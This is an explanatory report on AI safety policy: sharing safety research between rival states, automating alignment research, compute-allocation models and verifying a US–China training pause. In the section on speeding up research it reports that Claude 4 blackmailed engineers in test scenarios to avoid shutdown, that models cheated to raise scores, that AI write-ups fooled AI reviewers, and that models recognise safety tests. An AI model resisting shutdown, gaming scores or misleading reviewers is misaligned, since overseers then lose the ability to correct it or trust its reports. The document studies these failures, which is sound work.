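Gan considers much more radical sharing, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies are far less open than this. They publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals. If companies shared only their safety research, they would still compete to build the most capable AI.

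### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of safety work in which geopolitical rivals might cooperate. For each, they consider whether cooperation could advance AI generally, help one country more than another, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

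A tool that confirms how much compute a training run used probably won't make anyone's model more capable. A country might hide a backdoor in a jointly developed tool to fake compliance, but the developers could reduce that danger by publishing the code and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know, so countries would probably have to reveal little to agree on them. They might still try to write standards that favoured their own companies.

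Infrastructure is harder to share because the computers and software used for safety experiments can also support capability research. Evaluations can involve state secrets, especially tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

None of these four areas consists of methods for aligning a model, though the case for safety research depends most on rivals sharing those methods. The closest precedent is the United States describing nuclear safety devices to the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues point out that those devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Alignment methods may be harder to share safely, because explaining how to train a safe model could mean explaining much of how to train a capable one. Bucknall and colleagues do think a state could share a method that reliably reduced the risk of AI copying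 and improving itself without human approval, if the method revealed nothing commercially or militarily sensitive.

Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Published methods therefore have a good chance of reaching Chinese researchers, but Chinese companies may not use them.

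The evidence on Chinese companies is mostly about promises and attitudes. By April 2025, several leading developers had signed voluntary safety commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry. In 2026, Asia Society described laboratories that treat safety mainly as compliance, which leaves some doubt about whether they would accept a large safety tax voluntarily. Someone with a conclusive solution might therefore do better to convince officials in Beijing than the companies' engineers.

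Neither source measures how many Chinese models use safeguards that American companies have published. Researchers could learn more by testing successive Chinese models for a particular published safeguard. With open-weight models, they would also need to test whether the safeguard still works after users modify the model.

### What alignment would leave unsolved

If every developer had a reliable alignment method and used it, AI systems would pursue the aims their developers intended, but some people would still intend harm. Emery and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguish the problem of controlling AI from the political problem of people using it against others. Alignment could solve the control problem without solving the political problem.

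Deliberate misuse would still be possible. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government. A thief with the design of a physical weapon may lack the materials to build it, but a cyberweapon's code is the weapon itself. An aligned model's stolen weights would also be a usable weapon if the thief had enough compute to run the model and could retrain it to serve new aims. Preventing such misuse requires security and limits on access.

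Alignment could make the concentration of power more dangerous, because a would-be dictator has more use for an AI that obeys. Some ways of making AI safer could also concentrate power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy to a somewhat more cautious developer can make a disaster more likely, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. The model counts only disasters, so an outcome in which one company or country has unrivalled power over everyone else counts as a success.

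States could also still go to war. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI system that lets one country locate another's nuclear weapons and perhaps destroy them before they can be used in retaliation. In a crisis, the threatened country might launch its weapons while it still could, even though the AI was doing exactly what its owners wanted.

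## How far safety research can be sped up

More money and compute would speed up safety research, but doubling the budget probably wouldn't halve the time needed to find a solution, because some experiments have to follow others and some can't begin until new models exist. AI can now do part of the research faster and far more cheaply than people, but it does best on problems where results can be clearly scored. Such problems make up much of capability research but only the easier part of alignment.

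### What limits the research

One limit on speeding up safety research is the number of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far fewer researchers than exciting research directions. Money can attract newcomers, but they need time to learn the field, and teaching them leaves experienced researchers less time for their own work.

Compute is another limit, since safety researchers compete for it with capability researchers and paying customers. Researchers outside the frontier companies also lack full access to the strongest models. They can study the internals of an open-weight model, but they can usually only send questions to a closed one and read its answers.

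Some problems appear only when models gain a new ability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at Anthropic. Nearly all of the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models. But Claude 4 could also use software tools to carry out tasks, and in tests with fictional scenarios it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers could hardly have studied that failure in a model that couldn't act for itself, however large their budget. The case supports Amodei's view that time for safety work is worth more now than it was in 2023.

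Even with enough people, chips and models, some research steps must happen in sequence, because researchers use the result of one experiment to design the next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a longer run on the same chips allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Suppose a 12-month safety project consists of six months of work that people can divide among themselves and six months of experiments that must run one after another. Doubling the staff and compute would shorten the first part to three months but leave the second at six, so the project would take nine months. With ten times the resources, it would still take more than six and a half months.

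Gan assumes even weaker returns in the model of how an AI company divides its compute. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by studying models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Under these assumptions, doubling safety compute would speed up learning by only about a fifth, so 12 months' work would take about ten. The real returns could be better or worse.

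### AI as a researcher

AI labour could relieve the shortage of people. To measure how good AI is at research, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems like those frontier developers work on, such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model they were testing chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. This separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

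Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the same problems with the same coding assistant, at least two to a problem. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, typically needing about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

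This ratio measures how quickly a model reaches a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at how good the final result was after all 40 hours, and found that this measure had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The second measure matters more for using AI to solve problems that people have failed to solve, and it is improving much more slowly.

The tasks also had fast, reliable scores, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems and retested two older Claude models, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to choose which problems are worth solving. That choice is a large part of the work in alignment, where nobody knows quite what a solution would look like.

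None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The problems may have rewarded good combinations of known methods. A greater worry is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, while the strongest experts measured the role of luck in their first experiment. A false success in capability research mostly wastes compute, but in safety research it could persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

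AI might also reduce the number of experiments that must run in sequence, since researchers needn't run an experiment if they can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have so far closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and if the trend continues, they would close 90 percent of it by October 2030. That would help, but it is a long time to wait if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

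Researchers have also tried using AI to work on alignment problems directly. Wen and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, much as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. A perfect method would make the strong model perform as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine copies of Claude closed 97 percent of the gap to that level on one set of data. The work took 800 hours in total across the copies and cost about $18,000.

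In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI researchers ten common faults to reduce, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and learned from the score. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden for each fault, and the leading method improved the result on every hidden test.

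Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the AI researchers closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the people closed 20 percent. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

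The comparison favors the AI because it could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The work was also mostly on small models, although the methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. The study is good evidence that AI can quickly search through possible fixes for a fault that people already know how to measure.

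### Alignment problems without a score

Chen and colleagues chose those faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They left out harder problems, such as supervising a system on tasks that people can't judge well, or finding information that a model has learned but doesn't include in its answers.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing such problems to AI could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive them. Developers have to combine many results into one judgement about the next model, and when the work is hard to check, some mistakes will get through. The forum version adds that these mistakes will tend to be correlated, because the AIs share training and their studies share assumptions.

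Running a hundred more copies of the same AI researcher would do little to reduce the chance of missing a danger, because the copies would share blind spots. Suppose three studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. The chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they have the same blind spot. Human researchers share biases too, but AI would produce many more results for people to check.

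Checking automated research is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when. Using AI to check AI helps only up to a point. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that some AI write-ups convinced AI reviewers that a model had accomplished something when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

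Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models they tested. But they had carefully designed their tasks and instructions to prevent it, and spent about 30 hours creating each task. Automation saves less human time if people must put that much care into every problem.

### Whether AI speeds up capabilities more

AI labour can change whether safety or capability research finishes first only if it speeds up one more than the other. Suppose that, without AI's help, safety research would take four years and capability research three. For safety research to finish first, its speedup would have to be more than a third larger than that of capability research. If AI instead made capability research three times as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the gap would grow from one year to 20 months.

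Capability researchers can often use a test score to tell whether a change has made a model better, so AI can try many changes without much supervision. Many TasteVal tasks can be judged this way. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, because frontier research involves far more compute and messier problems. If the results are even roughly right, though, AI labour could leave safety researchers with less time.

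Safety research could instead gain more than capability research. If safety research mainly lacks people, cheap AI researchers would help it a great deal. Some safety experiments need only one chip for half an hour, while capability researchers depend on large training runs that extra labour can't easily shorten. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. A company can influence which gains more by deciding what its AI works on, as Anthropic does for 14 days after training a new frontier model.

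In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the demanding target of building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Reaching it would let developers do as well as they could have with human labour alone, but much faster. Carlsmith thinks people can do a lot to improve the odds of success. But in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he warns that if the problem needs a lot of labour and AI can't supply it, developers would have to "really, really hold back the capability frontier." Developers who rely on automated safety research still need a way to slow down, because nobody will know whether it will work until late in the race.

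### How well alignment methods work

Kutasov and colleagues made considerable progress on the blackmail problem. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

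Examples in which the *user* faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better still. The researchers matched their best result from direct training with one twenty-eighth as much of this data. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas direct training had improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Training a model on documents about its intended character and on stories about well-behaved AI helped too, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment.

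In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another way to influence what a model learns. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the documents.

These advances are useful, but they came from experiments on older models and mostly concerned one family of failures. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalisation is a central part of the problem because a developer can't train a model on every situation it will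 meet.

Success is also hard to confirm because models often recognise safety tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment after it had become much better at spotting such tests.

Some safety problems are getting harder as models improve. Researchers often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. His team has responded by moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research that could help within about 18 months. That makes sense if dangerous systems are near, but it leaves fewer people working on basic questions that could take much longer to answer.

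In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The essay is adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff.

### What extra safety compute might achieve

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how far additional safety research could reduce the danger. It covers one company during an 18-month takeoff, in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the top human experts.

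1. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.
2. Capabilities advance faster as compute grows and as stronger models speed up the research. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving capability research's share would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months.
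3. Part of the danger comes from each month of running a model at a given level, and part from each step to a stronger one. Three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability gains. If nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe adds up to 75 percent.
4. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by *e*^(−*S*). At the starting share, about eight months of safety work halves the danger from then on.

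Under Gan's rule that takes compute from customers and leaves capability research at full speed, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff. If safety research gets a constant share of compute, that share can be as high as about 15 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent.

Spending more of the compute early produces the larger fall, from 75 to 51 percent (or from 25 to 14). Safety research then starts with more than a third of the company's compute, and its share returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability gains. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

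Gan also tested rules that could slow capability research. With the same limit on customers' losses, the best of these rules was less than one percentage point better. This is encouraging for people who want more safety research without a slowdown, but it applies only when customers sacrifice fairly little. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, which starts at 75 percent, under the best rules Gan found for larger sacrifices.

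| Services customers give up | Capability research at full speed | Also slowed, customers can use the freed compute | Also slowed, customers can't use it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The end of the takeoff frees the compute that capability research no longer needs. In this model, a company that cut more than two thirds of its customers' services would still face a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it didn't slow down.

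### When slowing down becomes the better choice

Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level. At the 15 percent safety share, a unit of compute moved from capability research cuts about 25 percent more danger than a unit moved from customers, but customers then wait longer for the best models and for the freed compute. If they could use all of that compute at once, they lose a lot by waiting, and it is better to take the safety compute from their present services. Otherwise they lose less, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too.

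The better source of extra safety compute also depends on how much of the company's compute already goes to capability research. If the share is above about 64 percent, taking a little away causes so short a delay that the extra compute should always come from there. Anthropic may already be above that level. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users, so research alone could be below 64 percent. Gan still concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work.

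The answer reverses if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, because extra time then adds little knowledge. Strong confidence in safety research is therefore partly a reason to slow down.

These results rest on judgements about one hypothetical laboratory. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, as they do in Gan's model of three racing companies. Gan assumed the division of compute, and chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, a figure adapted from the same project. The model assumes that safety research works, so it can't be evidence for that.

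The model accounts for rivals only through a 12-month limit on delay. In the model, the danger also ends with the takeoff, perhaps because the final AI helps to align its successors. If the danger continued, one of Gan's fixed rules would leave the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent. Even so, the advice to spend heavily on safety early is among the more practical results.

### What companies promise and what they spend

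In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Because that amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, the pledged compute would be 2 percent of it. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a larger commitment that would also grow with the budgets.

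The best available figure for what happens in practice is much lower. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Staff labelled the work as best they could, and a single week may not be typical. The estimate also covers only research compute. If research used three quarters of the company's compute, safety would get 4.5 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's starting case.

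By Gan's formulas, a laboratory that raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third would build safety knowledge about two thirds faster, so 12 months of safety work would take about seven. The extra compute would come from capability research, which would slow by about 16 percent.

Outsiders would struggle to check a pledge to spend that much on safety. Gan quotes Anthropic as planning its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The White House accord of September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research. Companies could start by publishing regular figures and explaining what they count as safety, which would take little effort.

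AI labour lets the same money buy more research. The automated researchers that studied weak supervision cost about $22 an hour, according to Anthropic. At that price, the £15 million that Britain's Alignment Project started with would buy roughly 900,000 hours of similar work. It would be much harder to find enough experienced people to choose the problems and check the results.

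## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

If the United States and China agreed today to stop very large training runs, inspectors could probably confirm that neither was carrying one out in a known data centre. They would have more trouble ruling out a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, and would be very unlikely to find secret research that used only a few chips. Verification would also get harder each year, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

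### Why inspectors would start with chips

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres weren't running banned training, that new chips went only to those data centres, that nobody had hidden a large stock of older chips, and that nobody was doing banned research. Koopmanschap and Barten studied the first three tasks in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), using measures from eight proposals for international agreements. They expect hidden chips to be the biggest problem.

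Proposals to verify and enforce a pause usually focus on compute because chips, unlike data or training methods, can't be copied or emailed. Large training runs also need buildings and a lot of power, which outsiders can detect, and governments can restrict who buys the chips.

Very few firms can make frontier AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to manufacture these chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips at present. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period when this concentration makes controls practical is getting shorter.

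Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". They would rather limit compute than rely on tests for dangerous abilities, because a test finds only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. They compare their system to income tax, in which legislators set the rate, employers withhold the tax and auditors look for unpaid tax. A pause would similarly need rules, ways to prevent violations, and ways to detect any that still occur.

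### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. It would show when chips went missing, and inspectors could compare it with the chips they found in a data centre. It wouldn't show what a chip was doing, and at first it would leave out the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

No international register of AI chips exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

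Location checks would show whether a chip had left the place where its owner registered it. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

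The method can't find a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse, or on a ship. Owners can also delay a reply to hide where a chip is, use unusually fast private cables to make it seem closer to a server, or take control of the server itself. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cruder check, in which officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate.

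Location checks are close to practical use. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require such checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could carry out such checks. Nvidia did not put this in writing.

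*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills. Even if the act becomes law, it will cover only American exports. A mutual pause would need the same checks on chips inside the United States and on chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

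### Looking into data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out in satellite images. But a site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

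One researcher's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use steady power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although those near the upper end would be hard to hide.

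Inspectors who know where a data centre is can visit it, count chips, read serial numbers and install cameras, as governments and international agencies already do in other fields. But counting isn't enough. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly fooled inspectors using dummy servers with realistic labels and serial numbers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment actually works. If they inspect by video, they should ask staff to do unexpected things, because software can now fake live video.

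Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic to find out what working chips are doing. Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The chips' owners were cooperating, however, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. The evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit could see far more, but no treaty governs their work.

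Training records would let inspectors check a run after it had finished. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result. If the records were false for one stretch in 20, checking 60 stretches would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The records would expose a developer that misdescribed a declared run, but not one that trained a second model on chips nobody knew about. These methods still need research. The developer would also have to let somebody handle its model and data, perhaps on a computer cluster that both countries trusted.

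### Chips that enforce the limit

Better hardware could make a pause less dependent on site visits. In one design, each chip would need a coded licence to renew its allowance of computation. If the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow to about 1 percent of its normal speed. A government could prevent a forbidden run instead of discovering it later.

No such chip is yet reliable enough to enforce a pause. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to spread it widely enough. On that estimate, if they began in early 2027, it would become widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips would still work without a licence. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, so a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari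 rates 20 hardware-related measures and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

A simpler proposal is to limit how fast chips can exchange data outside a small group, which would make it harder to combine them for a large training run. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the technique is improving.

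China and the United States would also have to agree on who controls an off-switch, since neither is likely to accept chips that the other could disable. Requiring both governments to approve each licence would prevent either from cheating alone, but it would also let either shut down the other's data centres by withholding its approval. Even the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill.

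### Spies and informants

These checks would do little to find a site that a government had deliberately hidden, so finding one would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and people willing to talk. Scher (2026) compares 28 possible measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and considers these two the most promising against secret projects. Agencies can intercept messages, track chip purchases and notice when well-known researchers stop publishing or move. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means to check compliance, and forbade interference with them.

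Intelligence agencies can miss a weapons programme or report one that does not exist. They failed to recognise the full extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, the American and British governments went to war partly over Iraqi weapons programmes that no longer existed. A false alarm during a pause could lead a country to resume AI development or attack a harmless data centre.

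Informants can report things that leave no physical trace, such as an order to mislabel a training run. Scher suggests paying them, protecting their identity and offering asylum to their families. America's financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), which then went to the House of Representatives. Informants could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines (New Kerala, *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports*, 2026). The bill would be a useful model, but it deals with illegal exports, and nobody has created an international scheme for informants on secret AI projects.

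A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. No country has ever used that right. Governments may be equally reluctant to accuse a major power over AI, especially if the evidence would expose a spy.

### How long a secret project would need

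There is no good public estimate of how long a country could hide an AI project, but it is easier to work out how little time the project might need. The draft treaty's figures imply that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, hidden clusters would take the times below to reach three of the caps suggested in various proposals.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
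|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 16 weeks | 3 years | about 300 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 16 weeks | 31 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 11 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 16 weeks |

These times are for a single uninterrupted run. Real projects also involve experiments and failed attempts, so they would take longer, perhaps several times as long. Inspectors would still have only months to find a site of the largest size shown. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a cap of 10²⁵, which a hidden site of 10,000 chips could reach in less than two weeks.

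A low cap improves safety by leaving a margin for better training methods, but it also weakens safety because cheaters need fewer chips to exceed it and inspectors must watch many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s.

Any fixed cap also weakens with time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in just over two years. Satellites can usually find the larger site, but the smaller one would look like a hotel from above. More powerful chips would shrink the site further.

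Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. That would keep the written rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller sites after each reduction. The panel might also miss an advance made in secret.

This is why the draft treaty would restrict research as well as compute. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If methods improved at a tenth of their present speed, the number of chips needed would take about 21 years to fall tenfold, instead of two. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas, but even a partly effective ban could give inspectors many more years.

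### Whether anyone could check research

Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips. Most large clusters would be under observation, and inspectors could review the code for every sizeable run and ask about unfamiliar methods. They could stop the team from using big data centres even if they never found its small laboratory.

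Reviewing code would be difficult because safety research and capability research look alike. A researcher who trains a model to report its mistakes and one who trains it to solve harder problems may use the same chips, similar data and almost identical programs. Scher suggests that organisations register their plans in advance, and that an AI system review their code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Registration would help honest researchers avoid mistakes. But both measures require judging where research will lead, which Scher admits is inherently hard.

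Inspectors can check how much compute a laboratory used more easily than what it was used for. A treaty could therefore give each laboratory a fixed amount of compute for any research and require it to publish the results, much as Lifland and colleagues propose for companies' safety compute. The drawback is that researchers on a secret project could read the results too.

AI that can do AI research would also make secret projects harder to detect. At present, a serious project needs scarce experts. Perhaps tens of thousands of them work at or near the frontier worldwide. Inspectors can interview these experts, and any of them might talk. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. A project with 500 members would have a 99 percent chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 members would have an 18 percent chance. If AI did most of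 the research, 20 people might be enough.

Scher adds that governments could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers, without raising the same legal and moral objections. That would work on declared chips, but not on a stolen or downloaded model running in a hidden cluster. This limitation is a strong argument for agreeing to a pause before AI can do research by itself, and by late 2026 there may not be much time left to do so.

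### A pact between countries that don't trust each other

Supporters of verification don't expect it to be perfect. Wagman, a former Israeli official who worked on international rules against money laundering, says the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each country does better by complying. She would ask the two governments to agree only on a few catastrophes that both want to avoid, such as AI that copies itself or escapes control, and to leave aside privacy, censorship and military AI.

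Both countries would choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, they would slow or stop particular kinds of development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter Amodo, likewise argues that technical checks can replace naive trust, as they did in nuclear agreements.

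The less likely detection was, the larger the penalty would have to be. In the earlier stag hunt example, with an 8 percent risk of losing control, a country that broke a pause could expect to gain a fifth of the value of victory. To deter it, the penalty would have to be worth more than two-fifths of victory if the chance of being caught was one in two, and more than victory itself if the chance was one in five. Sanctions might be enough in the first case, but it is hard to think of anything short of war that would be enough in the second. A country that had already built a controllable superintelligence might not fear either penalty.

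Some of Wagman's warning signs would also be hard for a rival to check. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country uses, but only someone inside a company can see how much of its research is done by AI. Tests are of limited help because a company can hide its best model. Scher thinks test results could justify further investigation but could not prove a violation. Once a warning sign appeared, the leading country would have a reason to argue that it didn't count.

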